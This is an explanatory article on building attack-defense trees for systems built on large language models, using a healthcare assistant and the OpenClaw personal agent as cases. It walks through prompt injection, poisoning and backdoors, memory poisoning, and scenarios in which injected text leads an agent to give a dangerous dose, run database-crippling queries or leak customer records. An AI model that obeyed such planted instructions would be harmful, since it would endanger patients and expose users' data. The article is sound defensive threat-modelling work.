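# Attack-defense trees for systems built on large language models

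## What attack trees and attack-defense trees are

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks down an attacker's goal into the ways of achieving it. The goal is the root, at the top of the tree. Below it are sub-goals, which the analyst divides further until reaching steps that need no more breaking down, called leaves. An attack-defense tree also contains countermeasures, each attached to the node it should stop. Security analysts use these trees to see which routes lead to a goal, estimate which route is cheapest or most likely, and decide where to spend money on protection.

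Attack trees come from fault trees, which safety engineers have used since the 1960s to trace how critical infrastructure can fail. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, named and popularized the security version, using a safe as his first example. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly and come back later. For most of the method's history, analysts applied it to targets such as safes, passwords, encrypted e-mail and cash machines. More recently, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, drew attack-defense trees for a healthcare assistant built around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text in reply to text. The basic notation is the same in both cases, and a much smaller example is enough to explain it.

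### Gates and minimal attacks

*An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-leaf tree whose goal is to get somebody's PIN. The tree comes from *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022).

```
Get PIN  (OR)
    pilfer notebook  (n)
    cryptoattack  (AND)
        intercept transactions  (t)
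        use of weak plain RSA  (p)
```

The word in capitals after a node is its gate, the rule for how the node's children achieve it. A node with an OR gate is achieved if any one child succeeds, and a node with an AND gate only if all of them do, in any order or at the same time. So the attacker gets the PIN either by stealing the notebook that holds it or by intercepting transactions that a weak form of RSA (a common encryption method) fails to protect. As a formula, the tree is n OR (t AND p).

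Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues define an attack as any set of leaves, and it succeeds if those leaves together make the root true. The set {t} fails because intercepted transactions are useless while the encryption holds. The set {n, t, p} succeeds but includes unnecessary steps. A minimal attack is a successful attack that fails if any step is removed, and this tree has two, {n} and {t, p}. (The 2022 paper counts three successful attacks, but its own definition also includes {n, t} and {n, p}.) In a tree with only OR and AND gates, adding a step never makes a successful attack fail, so the minimal attacks determine all the other successful ones. They also determine what the defender must prevent, which here is the theft of the notebook and at least one of t and p.

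The third gate, sequential AND (SAND), requires all its children to be completed in a fixed order. The leaf p describes a weakness on the bank's side, not an act of the attacker. Attack trees mix the two freely, which causes trouble later. Suppose p instead read "decrypt the captured transaction". The attacker could not start it before finishing t, so the AND gate would become a SAND gate. The minimal attacks would contain the same leaves, but t would have to come first.

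Analysts were already using ordered gates informally when *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) gave SAND, the ordered AND gate, its first formal foundation. In the paper's example, an attacker wants full administrator rights on a file server. One route has three steps that must happen in order: upload a list of trusted machines through a flaw in the file-transfer service, use that trust to run commands remotely, then overflow a memory buffer on the server itself. The other route exploits two buffer overflows, one in the remote-login service and one in its encryption library, in either order. The paper assigns times of 3, 5 and 7 to the ordered steps, which add up to 15. It assigns 8 and 9 to the unordered steps, which can run side by side and so take 9 in total. The fastest attack therefore takes 9. If the analyst had drawn the first route with a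 plain AND gate, its time would have been 7, and it would have looked like the faster route.

### Working out a value from the leaves upward

Time is an attribute, a quantity that the analyst estimates at the leaves and then calculates for each node up to the root. Schneier's rule for cost is that an OR node takes the value of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children's values. Neither source of the PIN tree gives costs, so the ones here are invented: 50 for stealing the notebook, 30 for intercepting transactions and 40 for exploiting the weak encryption. The cryptoattack then costs 30 + 40 = 70, and the root costs 50, the smaller of 50 and 70, so a rational thief would steal the notebook.

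Adding up the cost of each minimal attack and taking the lowest total gives the same figure without the tree, since {n} costs 50 and {t, p} costs 70. The two methods don't agree for every attribute. In *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), Mauw and Oostdijk defined the meaning of an attack tree as the collection of attacks it describes. Two trees with different shapes can therefore have the same meaning, and an attribute should have the same value on both. They proved that it does if the OR and AND rules each ignore order and grouping, and the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. Cost meets these conditions, since x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z). So does the minimum skill level an attacker needs, which takes the minimum at OR nodes and the maximum at AND nodes.

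Their counterexample is the cost of defending against every attack in the tree. The natural rule is to add costs at an OR node, because the defender must block every alternative, and to take the minimum at an AND node, because blocking one necessary step is enough. Suppose a thief can intercept transactions at either of two places, each of which costs the bank 5 to secure, and better encryption, which would block both attacks, costs 3. Working up the tree, the bank compares 5 + 5 with 3 and pays 3. Working from the list of attacks, it finds two, one for each place, and blocks each for 3. The total is 6 because the same encryption is counted twice. The two methods therefore give different costs for the same attacks. Anyone who invents a new score for attack trees, as people applying them to language models do, needs to check this condition.

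### Defense nodes, and attacks on defenses

Schneier's trees had no nodes for countermeasures, so he represented a countermeasure by changing a value in the tree. In his safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. He suggested paying that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000. The cheapest such attack then costs $60,000, presumably to hire thugs instead. This method works for "what if" questions, but the tree doesn't show the pay rise and has no place for an attacker's response to a defense.

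Several groups tried to add defenses to attack trees, some only at the leaves. The attack-defense tree takes its name from the version in *Attack–Defense Trees* by Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2012), which followed a 2010 conference paper and appeared in print in 2014. This version has attack nodes and defense nodes. Every node, at any level of the tree, can have children of its own type, which refine it through OR or AND, and one child of the opposite type, which counters it. A defense can therefore be broken down into sub-measures or countered by an attack, which another defense can counter in turn, and so on. The limit of one countermeasure per node does not reduce what the tree can express, because that countermeasure can be refined into several measures. The root can be of either type.

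In the article's example, the root is a defense, the confidentiality of data in a hosting center. In one branch, the defender places a security guard in the building. The guard carries keys to every room, so an attacker may bribe the guard, steal the keys, or overpower the guard, which takes both superior numbers and weapons. The defender adds video cameras to counter all three attacks. In the password branch, dictionary attacks led to rules for strong passwords, which led people to write their passwords on notes that somebody else can find.

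We can add a defense to the PIN tree, in which the owner locks the notebook in a drawer (d), and a counterattack, in which the thief forces the lock (e).

```
Get PIN  (OR)
    pilfer notebook  (n)
        defense: lock the notebook away  (d)
            attack: force the lock  (e)
    cryptoattack  (AND)
        intercept transactions  (t)
        use of weak plain RSA  (p)
```

In the simplest interpretation Kordy and colleagues offer, a countered node holds if the node itself holds and its countermeasure does not. The notebook branch becomes n AND NOT (d AND NOT e). With the lock in place, d is true and the branch reduces to n AND e, so the minimal attacks are now {n, e} and {t, p}.

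Costs follow the same pattern. In their scheme for finding the attacker's cheapest route, the defender's own action has infinite cost because the attacker can't prevent it at any price. The attacker can instead attack the defense, which adds a finite cost to that of the original step. If the lock costs 30 to force, the notebook route costs 50 + 30 = 80 and the cryptoattack still costs 70, so the cheapest attack rises from 50 to 70. If the lock costs only 10 to force, the notebook route costs 60 and remains the cheapest. Any lock that costs more than 20 to force raises the cost of the cheapest attack as much as an unbreakable lock would, because the cryptoattack is then cheaper than the notebook route.

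Under this reading, every defense works completely or not at all. The article also allows graded readings, such as one with the values ineffective, partially effective and fully effective. With a lock of medium quality, the theft of the notebook is then partially effective if the thief does not force the lock, and fully effective if he forces it completely. The article does not include the SAND gate. Jhawar and colleagues listed combining SAND with defense nodes as future work, and Nagaraja and Bahsi use both in the same trees.

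### What a system built on a language model consists of

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. In the products that worry security analysts, the ability to look things up, change records or send messages comes mostly from the software around the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi analyze an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. Many systems built on language models have the same parts, though the names vary.

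A web application handles the login and the user's session. The orchestrator is the software layer behind it that plans tasks, calls tools and passes context to and from the model. In the healthcare assistant, the orchestrator has a planner that lays out the steps and prompt templates, an executor that makes the calls, and a data pipeline that holds intermediate results. Tools are functions the executor can call, such as a translator or an analytics service. Outside data comes from clinical knowledge bases, which other organizations may run, and a healthcare platform supplies patients' electronic records under its own access rules. Many systems also have a memory that keeps information between sessions. The model may run on the provider's machines or a third party's, and the provider may have trained it further on its own data.

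Suppose a patient asks whether a new drug is safe to take with their current prescriptions. The web application checks the patient's identity. The planner selects the information to retrieve, which is the patient's medication list and an entry from a drug database, and the executor fetches both. The orchestrator then combines the question, the medication list, the database entry and the developer's standing instructions into one prompt and sends it to the model. If the model's output contains another tool call, the orchestrator runs the tool and calls the model again with the result. Otherwise the answer goes back to the patient, and a summary may go into memory.

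All of that material reaches the model as one stretch of text. Developers can mark which parts are instructions and which are data, and they can train a model to respect the marks, but nothing enforces the difference the way a database enforces permissions. Prompt injection exploits this to get the model to follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system as a user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in content that the system will read later, such as a web page, an e-mail or an entry in that drug database. In that case the user is innocent and may well be the victim.

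### Three families of threat

Nagaraja and Bahsi sort the threats to their assistant into three categories. Conventional cyber threats target the platform. For example, an attacker may steal credentials or intercept and alter the traffic between two components (a man-in-the-middle attack). These attacks would also work on a platform without a language model. Adversarial machine learning threats exploit the fact that the model is a statistical system trained on data. An attacker may poison the training data, extract some of it from the model, or compute an input that looks harmless but reliably produces an error. Conversational threats work through the meaning of what the model reads. They include prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that persuade a model to act against its safety training).

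Researchers have studied each family of attacks at length, often in isolation, but in a working system attacks from one family can enable attacks from another. The white-box version of the computed-input attack requires the attacker to know the model's internal parameters, and Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that getting them may first take an ordinary break-in to some part of the infrastructure. Indirect prompt injection can likewise begin with a compromised data flow or third-party knowledge source.

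A list of threats cannot record such dependencies. In the drug database example, an attacker steals a maintainer's password, edits one entry to include instructions to the model, and waits for a patient to ask about that drug. The model then recommends a dangerous dose. A list would have "credential theft" and "prompt injection" in separate rows, each with its own severity rating. The stolen password might get a low rating because the database contains only public information about drugs. In a tree, both threats go under a SAND gate, with the theft first and unsafe medical advice as the root. This shows that a stronger login at the database would block this injection without any change to the model.

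## How a tree is built from a system description

An analyst who knows the system can draw a two-step tree, such as the one for the drug database, from memory. A tree for a whole system needs a procedure, so that the analyst doesn't overlook entire areas and others can check the result. Two recent procedures work in opposite directions. Nagaraja and Bahsi list the threats to each component and then sort them under attackers' goals. MATRA, a method tried on a personal agent, starts from the losses the owner fears most and works down to the attacks that could cause them.

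### From a diagram to a list of threats

The threats in the healthcare trees come from an earlier study by Nagaraja and Bahsi, *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025). They used openCHA, an open-source health assistant, as their model and drew a data flow diagram, which maps how data moves between entities (people and outside systems), processes and data stores. Their diagram has 5 entities, 7 processes, 4 data stores and 33 flows.

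The analysts then drew eight trust boundaries, each around components they assumed could trust one another. Four of these enclose the users, the healthcare platform with its patient database, the external resources, and the orchestrator. The other four concern the model: the data that enters and leaves it, the outside repository that supplies new versions, the part of the system that stores and deploys those versions, and the logs. They treated every flow that crosses a boundary as a possible attack route and assumed that flows inside a boundary were safe.

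Once the diagram was finished, they went through its elements using STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat whose initials spell its name. The examples here are from their study.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the healthcare assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another user or component | An attacker poses as the task planner and sends the model malicious prompts |
| Tampering | Altering data or code | An attacker puts instructions into a query on its way to the web application |
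| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An attacker edits the logs so that nobody can trace a bad treatment suggestion |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | An eavesdropper captures patient IDs from unencrypted traffic |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A flood of complex queries keeps doctors from getting answers |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | An attacker uses a poorly secured API key to change the model's parameters |

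The categories that apply depend on the type of element. Entities face spoofing and repudiation; data flows face tampering, disclosure and denial of service; data stores face those three and repudiation; and processes face all six. This diagram therefore has 10 + 99 + 16 + 42 = 167 combinations of element and category to consider, before the analyst sets aside any flows inside the boundaries.

How the analyst draws an element affects which threats the analysis finds. Nagaraja and Bahsi considered drawing the language model as a data store, which would have left out spoofing and elevation of privilege. They drew it as a process because it acts on its inputs and, if badly configured, could gain access to records or actions it should not have.

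The data pipeline, where the orchestrator keeps intermediate results, is inside the orchestrator's boundary, so under the study's rule its neighbors can trust it. Nagaraja and Bahsi examined it anyway and found that an attacker could alter its contents. They were right to check, because memory poisoning, one of the attacks in their later trees, targets this kind of storage. When one component passes text from outside the system to the next, applying the rule strictly would hide some of the most important attack routes.

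STRIDE's threat categories are not specific to language models, so the researchers took particular attacks from two catalogues. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American research organization MITRE, records the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from an open community of security specialists, ranks broad categories of risk. Seven of the ten OWASP entries in the edition they used had a counterpart in ATLAS. The other three were insecure output handling, excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) and overreliance. They added the first two to their taxonomy along with conventional attacks, and left out overreliance because they assumed that the model's outputs were trustworthy. The analysis therefore doesn't cover cases where an assistant invents a wrong dose without an attacker's involvement.

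### From the list to three trees

To turn the list into trees, Nagaraja and Bahsi chose three goals: intervening in medical procedures (G1), leaking electronic health records (G2) and disrupting access to them (G3). They placed each threat under the goals it could serve. Most branches have the same form, with the conditions an attacker needs first and the active attack after them. This is the G1 tree without its lowest level:

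```
Intervene in medical procedures  (OR)
    prompt injection  (SAND)
        control the prompt channel  (OR)
            hijacked account / hijacked device / malicious user /
            stolen API key / man in the middle
        deliver the prompt  (OR)
            direct injection / indirect injection
    LLM session mismanagement  (SAND)
        weak session handling  (OR)
            weak authentication / no isolation / no clearing of context
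        take over the session  (OR)
            session hijacking / session fixation
    orchestration errors  (SAND)
        compromised workflow  (OR)
            no integrity checks / weak authentication /
            unvalidated shared memory
        manipulate the orchestrator  (OR)
            task injection / task mismanagement /
            memory poisoning / agent in the middle
    model tampering  (SAND)
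        access to the model's files, no integrity checks  (AND)
        tamper with the model  (OR)
            poisoning / replacement / extraction
    man in the middle on the web session
```

In the prompt injection branch, the attacker first needs some control over what reaches the model. A malicious user already has it, but other attackers must take over an account, a device, an API key or a connection. The attacker can then inject the prompt directly, as plain instructions, altered request parameters, disguised text or a string found by optimization. The attacker can also inject it indirectly, through a translator, a knowledge base, a compromised tool or a person tricked into passing it on.

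The session branch covers the memory that links one question to the next. If the system doesn't separate users or clear old context, an attacker can steal a session token and take over a conversation in progress. In session fixation, the attacker plants a session identifier in advance and waits for the victim to use it. Either way, false context can change the advice a clinician receives.

An attacker who gets into the workflow can cause orchestration errors without access to the model. They can add a task, send tasks to the wrong component or in the wrong order, corrupt shared memory, or replace an outside tool with a fake that returns false data. The order of tasks matters clinically. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), the paper with attack trees only, gives the example of an insider who makes the orchestrator skip allergy screening before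 treatment.

Model tampering covers poisoning the training data and replacing the whole model with a malicious copy. Poisoning includes backdoors that only a certain phrase or patient attribute triggers. The 2025 study excluded training and fine-tuning, so this part of the trees goes beyond its assumptions. The last branch is an ordinary man-in-the-middle attack on the connection between the user and the web application.

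Two details of the model branch show how easily a tree can go wrong. The first is extraction, which means stealing the model's parameters or copying its behavior through repeated queries. Extraction may help an attacker prepare another attack, but it doesn't change anyone's treatment. Under an OR gate, it still counts as achieving the goal by itself. The second is the gate for poisoning, which should surely be an AND gate. The attack-tree paper requires all three of its conditions: access to the training data or pipeline, a planned retraining, and weak filtering of the data. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* joins the same conditions with "or". Read literally, that means a hospital meets the conditions for poisoning just by scheduling a retraining, even if nobody can reach the data.

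The G2 tree has three main branches. In the first, an attacker compromises the user's session through interception or prompt injection and reads what passes through it. In the second, the attacker compromises the model's session or its cache. Providers often reuse stored computations to save time, and if they don't separate these by user, one user's probing queries can recover parts of another's prompt. In the third, the attacker extracts patient data from the model itself, which is possible only if the model has memorized records from its training. The attacker may reconstruct actual text, infer a patient's likely attributes, or just establish that a certain patient's record was in the training set, which can itself breach confidentiality.

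G3 has seven branches: prompt flooding, orchestrator abuse such as endless loops between agents, exhaustion of memory or queues, attacks on outside tools, prompt injection, model tampering and abuse of weak access controls. Any one of five conditions is enough to open any branch: missing rate limits, poor session management, poor authentication, no input validation or unthrottled interfaces. Using the same conditions throughout saves work but fits some branches badly. For example, a missing rate limit is enough in the tree to let an attacker poison the assistant's fine-tuning data, though in practice it only helps with attacks such as prompt flooding.

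### What recurs across the goals

The threat list includes prompt injection twice, as tampering with the user's traffic and as tampering with the model. In the trees, it appears under all three goals, since attackers can use it to change advice, extract records or send the system into a loop. Man-in-the-middle attacks also appear under all three goals, and twice under G1. Session hijacking and fixation appear under G1 and G2, and model tampering under G1 and G3. An analyst can build these subtrees once and reuse them, changing only the harm at the root.

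Conditions that several attacks share are harder to see in a list than in a tree. The attack-tree paper points out that indirect prompt injection and knowledge-base poisoning both depend on the system accepting outside content without checking it. One check on incoming content could therefore address both attacks.

The number of times a condition recurs can also be a misleading guide to where to spend money. A single fix closes a branch only if every route through the branch needs the weakness it fixes. Weak authentication is a condition in two branches of G1, one of G2 and all of G3, but always under an OR gate. After it is fixed, an attacker can still use missing isolation to reach a session, or unvalidated memory to reach the orchestrator.

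The name "weak authentication" also covers different weaknesses. In the session branch, the system accepts forged or expired session tokens. In the orchestration branch, an internal interface doesn't check who is calling it, and better login for patients wouldn't fix that.

### Starting from the loss

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. Its method, Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment, adapts a risk assessment guide from the American standards institute NIST. It has four stages: analyze the system, assess the impact of possible losses, build the trees, and rate the risks. The test case is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and remember things between conversations.

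The example deployment is small but realistic. A developer runs an online booking platform alone and gives instructions to the OpenClaw agent through Telegram. The agent also reads and answers customers' e-mail. It can query the live database that holds customer records, bookings and invoices, and the database password is in a file in its workspace.

The analyst again draws a data flow diagram, but first uses it to identify assets. For each asset, the analyst asks the owner to rate the harm as low, moderate or high if a given threat source compromised the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The serious cases become impact scenarios, and each scenario becomes the root of a tree. OpenClaw has seven assets and nine scenarios.

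| Asset | Impact scenario | Property lost | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| API credentials | Theft of API keys | Confidentiality | High |
| Messaging accounts | Unauthorized messages to customers or contacts | Integrity | High |
| Workspace files | Leak of source code or secrets | Confidentiality | High |
| Conversation history and memory | Poisoning of long-term memory | Integrity | Moderate |
| The agent application | Weakening of security controls through a configuration change | Integrity | High |
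| Production database | Disruption of bookings and payments by heavy queries | Availability | High |
| Production database | Theft of customer data and booking records | Confidentiality | High |
| Production database | Corruption of booking or invoice records | Integrity | High |
| The platform's end users | Phishing of customers through the agent's messages | Confidentiality and integrity | High |

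Four threat sources have a way into the system and a plausible motive (or, for accidents, a plausible cause). They are a malicious customer with low technical capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider whose capability is between theirs, and accidents. The customer only has to write to support, because the agent is supposed to read that mail.

Below the root come three layers. Objectives are what must happen for the loss to occur, techniques are general methods of achieving an objective, and vectors are ways to use a technique in this particular deployment. Every scenario has two objectives, and both must succeed. For an attack, the first is always to manipulate the model's behavior. The second depends on the property at stake: sending data out for confidentiality, carrying out an unauthorized action for integrity, or consuming excessive resources for availability.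 Part of the tree for the disruption of bookings looks like this:

```
Bookings and payments disrupted  (AND)
    objective: manipulate the model's behavior
        technique: indirect prompt injection
            vector: a web page that the agent reads
    objective: consume excessive resources
        technique: run expensive queries  (OR)
            vector: join the bookings table with itself
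            vector: scan an entire table
            vector: open many database sessions at once
```

Here, a competitor hides an instruction in a web page that the developer later asks the agent to research. The agent reads the page and runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, the result would have ten billion rows. The website and the payment system stop working because they use the same database.

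For accidents, the first objective is unexpected behavior by the model rather than manipulation. Van hamme and colleagues imagine the developer asking the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid query but omits the condition "unpaid", so it also cancels paid bookings. The healthcare study excluded this kind of failure by assuming trustworthy outputs. An analyst who starts with a corrupted database has to ask how it could become corrupted, and honest mistakes are an obvious answer.

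Starting from losses doesn't guarantee completeness. Van hamme and colleagues rated the adversarial impact of altered workspace files as high, but none of their nine scenarios covers altering them, and the only workspace scenario is a leak. The workspace contains the source code and deployment scripts of the booking platform, so an attacker who changed them could do as much damage as one who read them. The gap is easy to find by comparing the ratings with the list of roots.

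### Choices the procedures leave open

In both procedures, the analyst decides how broad the root should be. "Intervene in medical procedures" covers very different harms, and the attack-tree paper divides it into four: misdiagnosis of a critical illness, unauthorized procedures, corrupted medication recommendations, and the mixing of one patient's context with another's. A branch's importance depends on the harm. Poor session management, for example, leads directly to mixed patient contexts, but to a misdiagnosis only under particular conditions. Narrower roots keep these differences visible but require more trees. MATRA limits the number of trees by dropping any pairing of threat source and scenario that lacks a motive or a way in, and any vector that the architecture doesn't allow.

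The analyst must also decide how far to refine each branch. A split is worth making if the children differ in difficulty or need different defenses. The three database vectors are worth separating because a time limit on queries stops the huge join and the full scan, while a cap on connections stops the flood of sessions. The four kinds of direct prompt injection in G1 might also have been worth separating, because a filter for disguised text may do little against plain instructions. But Nagaraja and Bahsi give direct injection a single score, the same one they give indirect injection, so the finer split does not affect the result.

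When to stop expanding the tree depends on what the analyst knows. Nagaraja and Bahsi work at the design stage and stop at threats for which they can find a comparable published vulnerability. MATRA uses source code and deployment settings, where available, and stops at a named channel such as a support e-mail or a database command. A design team can't name channels it hasn't chosen yet, but it can later replace each broad leaf with the channels it has built.

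The remaining choice is the catalogue, and its date matters because ATLAS is growing quickly. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes ATLAS as having 58 techniques, six of them specific to language models. *MITRE ATLAS explained* (Vectra AI) puts the total at 84 as of November 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases. It also describes a project that helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, with wider coverage of agents, and concluded a phase with the April 2026 updates. ATLAS also has a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. For OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) mapped observed attack patterns to ATLAS and identified techniques that attackers depend on, which would be a sensible first set of nodes for anyone analyzing that agent.

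The OWASP list for language model applications has also changed. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition to August 3, 2026. Prompt injection is still first, SC Media reports, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. The other seven, in order, are supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store text for retrieval), and improper handling of outputs. OWASP (2026) says in the September announcement that the project compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the categories are the same as in the 2025 edition, but eight changed places and one was renamed. A separate OWASP list for agentic applications, from December 2025,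 includes risks such as goal hijacking and rogue agents. Van hamme and colleagues consulted that list and the 2025 edition of the main one.

Updating the healthcare trees would take more than renumbering the entries. Excessive agency is now third, but none of the fifteen main branches covers it, although the 2025 study included it in its taxonomy. An analyst could add it to G1 as the condition that the orchestrator can order a procedure without a clinician's approval. MATRA covers the same problem under its objective of unauthorized action. Neither OWASP nor ATLAS can supply the vectors, because an OWASP entry is a broad category and an ATLAS technique is a general method. Only the data flow diagram shows which channels this system has.

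### Putting the assets in the tree

In both procedures, assets and components help the analyst find threats, but they have no nodes of their own below the root. *AADT* (Messe and Shaked, 2025) proposes an asset-driven attack-defense tree that adds assets and components as a third type of node, beside attacks and defenses. An asset node's children can be more specific types of that asset (refinement) or its parts (decomposition). Each asset node can have its own attacks and defenses, so the tree can describe a system at several levels of detail.

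An engineer can record a general attack and defense before choosing a product and add specific ones afterward. For an anti-spam product, the general attack is the injection of unexpected items. In the product's configuration files, this becomes command injection. Once the engineer chooses SpamTitan 7.07, the attack becomes specific: a remote attacker uses one of its web pages to insert a command into the file snmpd.conf. The defenses include validating input and keeping data separate from commands.

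Asset nodes would help separate the two meanings of weak authentication in the healthcare trees. One would belong to the web session and the other to the orchestrator's interface, making it clear that a fix for one is not a fix for both. The formal definition joins the parts of an asset with an AND, which suits protection because a system is safe only if all its parts are. But an attacker often needs to break only one part, so calculating the ease of an attack from the asset nodes would require an OR instead.

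Messe and Shaked acknowledge that their trees take a lot of work to build and can grow too large to understand. They justify the extra layer mainly by arguing that general defenses also cover undiscovered attacks. They cite an injection flaw found in Poetry, a tool for managing Python packages, and conclude that the anti-spam product is already secure against that attack because the tree includes defenses against command injection. This follows only if those defenses work against the new variant and are placed where it enters the system. Input checks on one configuration page don't protect a second page that lacks them, even if both pages fall under the same category in the tree.

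## Separating preconditions from execution

Almost every branch in the healthcare trees combines preconditions with an attack that becomes possible once they hold. Nagaraja and Bahsi add the resulting harm, which gives each threat three layers. Preconditions (P) are the system states, weaknesses or assumptions that the attack depends on. Execution (V) is the attack itself, such as submitting a malicious input or taking over a session. The final impact is the harm, such as a wrong diagnosis, leaked records or an outage.

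The paper uses indirect prompt injection as an example. A flat threat list would describe it in one line, as an attacker injecting a malicious prompt through an outside knowledge base. In the layered version, the precondition is that the assistant uses outside resources without sanitizing their content. The execution step is to hide an instruction in a source the assistant trusts. The final impact is that the assistant recommends a drug the patient must not take.

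The division is older. MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2023) for CAPEC, a catalogue of common attack patterns, lists separate fields for an attack's prerequisites, execution flow and consequences. The trees add gates between the layers.

### Order in the branch, harm at the root

The attack-defense trees join preconditions (P) and execution (V) with the ordered gate, as P SAND V. P is usually a group of alternatives under an OR gate, so V becomes possible as soon as one of them holds. The order reflects a dependency, since an attacker can't send a prompt from a clinician's account before getting into it. It also affects the scores, because Nagaraja and Bahsi let the difficulty of the preconditions change the difficulty of the attack that follows. But the gate doesn't represent how long a precondition lasts. A stolen session token satisfies P, but the attack fails if the token expires before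 the attacker sends the prompt.

Impact appears only at the root so that the analyst can reuse the nodes below it. An attacker may take over a session to change a treatment or to read records. The takeover is equally difficult in both cases, because its difficulty depends on things like network access and privileges. If the session node had its own impact rating, a path through it would count impact twice, once at that node and once at the root. The analyst would also need a separate copy of the node for each goal. Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore assign impact only to the goals, with a loss of integrity for G1 (intervening in procedures), of confidentiality for G2 (leaking records) and of availability for G3 (disrupting access).

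An unfinished attack therefore has no weight in its own tree. Someone who hijacks a clinician's account but fails to inject anything has still seen patients' records. G1 leaves out this disclosure, so the analyst has to make sure that G2 includes it, as it does here.

The trees don't follow the principle of reuse everywhere. Prompt injection requires control of the prompt channel under G1, but under G3 the absence of any one of five controls, including a rate limit, is enough. Nagaraja and Bahsi use the same execution step in both trees and score it from the same published vulnerabilities. Getting an instruction to the model is no easier for an attacker who wants to cause an endless loop than for one who wants to change a dose, so the preconditions should be the same too.

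### The orchestration branch

The orchestration branch of G1 has three alternative preconditions. Without integrity checks, the orchestrator accepts forged instructions and altered results as its own. With weak authentication, outsiders can call interfaces meant for internal components. If shared memory isn't validated, whatever one stage stores passes unchecked to the next. Four attacks can follow: task injection, misrouting of tasks, memory poisoning, and the replacement of a tool or agent with a fake.

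Suppose the precondition is that the orchestrator stores a patient's allergies in shared memory between planning and prompting, and nothing checks the entry before the next stage uses it. In the execution step, the attacker overwrites "penicillin" with "none". The model then reads the altered entry and recommends penicillin, which is the final impact.

Two OR gates joined by SAND give 3 × 4 = 12 minimal attacks, and some of them make little sense. For instance, unvalidated memory doesn't help an attacker impersonate a translation tool, because that attack depends on the orchestrator failing to check the tool's identity. Connecting each attack only to the weaknesses it uses would remove such combinations but take more nodes. Misrouting also fits poorly in an execution layer, because the attack-defense paper includes cases where an ordinary bug sends a task to the wrong place without an attacker.

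The branch also omits how the attacker gains access. Nagaraja and Bahsi write that these attacks often require internal access to the orchestration environment, for example through a compromised plugin interface, or a foothold in the network. The preconditions include neither. An attacker can exploit a missing integrity check only after reaching the place where it is missing.

*A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax* (Lallie, Debattista and Bal, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of precondition: the state of the target, whether the attacker can reach it, and the attacker's own capabilities, such as tools, skill and privileges. One of its examples, an attack on an old remote-copy service, requires all three kinds. The service must be available to the attacker, the target must trust the machine the attack comes from, and the attacker must already have a command line on a machine.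 In the more than 180 attack graphs and attack trees surveyed, reachability and capability appear less often than the state of the target.

The orchestration branch has the same gap, since it lists only states of the target. The prompt injection branch lists mostly attacker positions, such as control of an account or a device. The two branches therefore use "precondition" differently, although most attacks need both a flaw in the target and a position from which to exploit it. In the orchestration branch, P should be an AND of a route into the environment and a weakness to exploit there.

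### What a defender gains from the split

Even with these gaps, the split helps defenders find conditions that several attacks share, such as the unchecked outside content behind both indirect injection and knowledge-base poisoning. It also separates controls that deny the attacker a foothold from controls that limit what the attacker can do with one. For example, strong authentication between components keeps outsiders from adding tasks to the orchestrator, while a list of permitted tasks restricts which tasks an intruder can add.

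The difference matters most when the attacker has legitimate access. A malicious user of the assistant has already passed every login check, so a stronger login would not stop them. The defender has to limit what that user's prompts can achieve.

Van hamme and colleagues divide attacks at a later point. In one of their OpenClaw scenarios, a malicious customer e-mails support with instructions hidden in an attachment, perhaps as invisible characters. The agent reads them, queries the customer database and sends other customers' records to the attacker within a single turn. The attacker needs no foothold, so a layer for footholds would be almost empty here. It is more useful to separate manipulating the model from what the agent can then do, as MATRA's two objectives do.

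The healthcare trees have no node for that later stage of prompt injection. Delivery of the prompt is the last step before the root. A defense such as clinician approval of risky actions therefore has to go on the delivery node, even though it doesn't stop delivery.

### Missing controls and stolen sessions

Some preconditions are events, such as the theft of a session, and others are missing controls. All five preconditions of G3 are missing or poor controls. This causes a problem when the tree also has defense nodes, because "no rate limit" can appear as a precondition with "rate limit" as the defense against it.

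Let p be the precondition and d the defense. In the simplest reading of a countered node, the attacker has what they need if p AND NOT d. But p means the same as NOT d, so the formula reduces to NOT d. The duplicate is harmless as long as the analyst remembers that p is NOT d, but an analyst who treats p and d as independent can describe a system that both has a rate limit and lacks one.

Nagaraja and Bahsi assume no defenses at the start, so every precondition of G3 already holds and the attacker has nothing to do in the precondition layer. P is true, and P SAND V reduces to V. The layer is then a checklist of controls to build rather than a stage of the attack.

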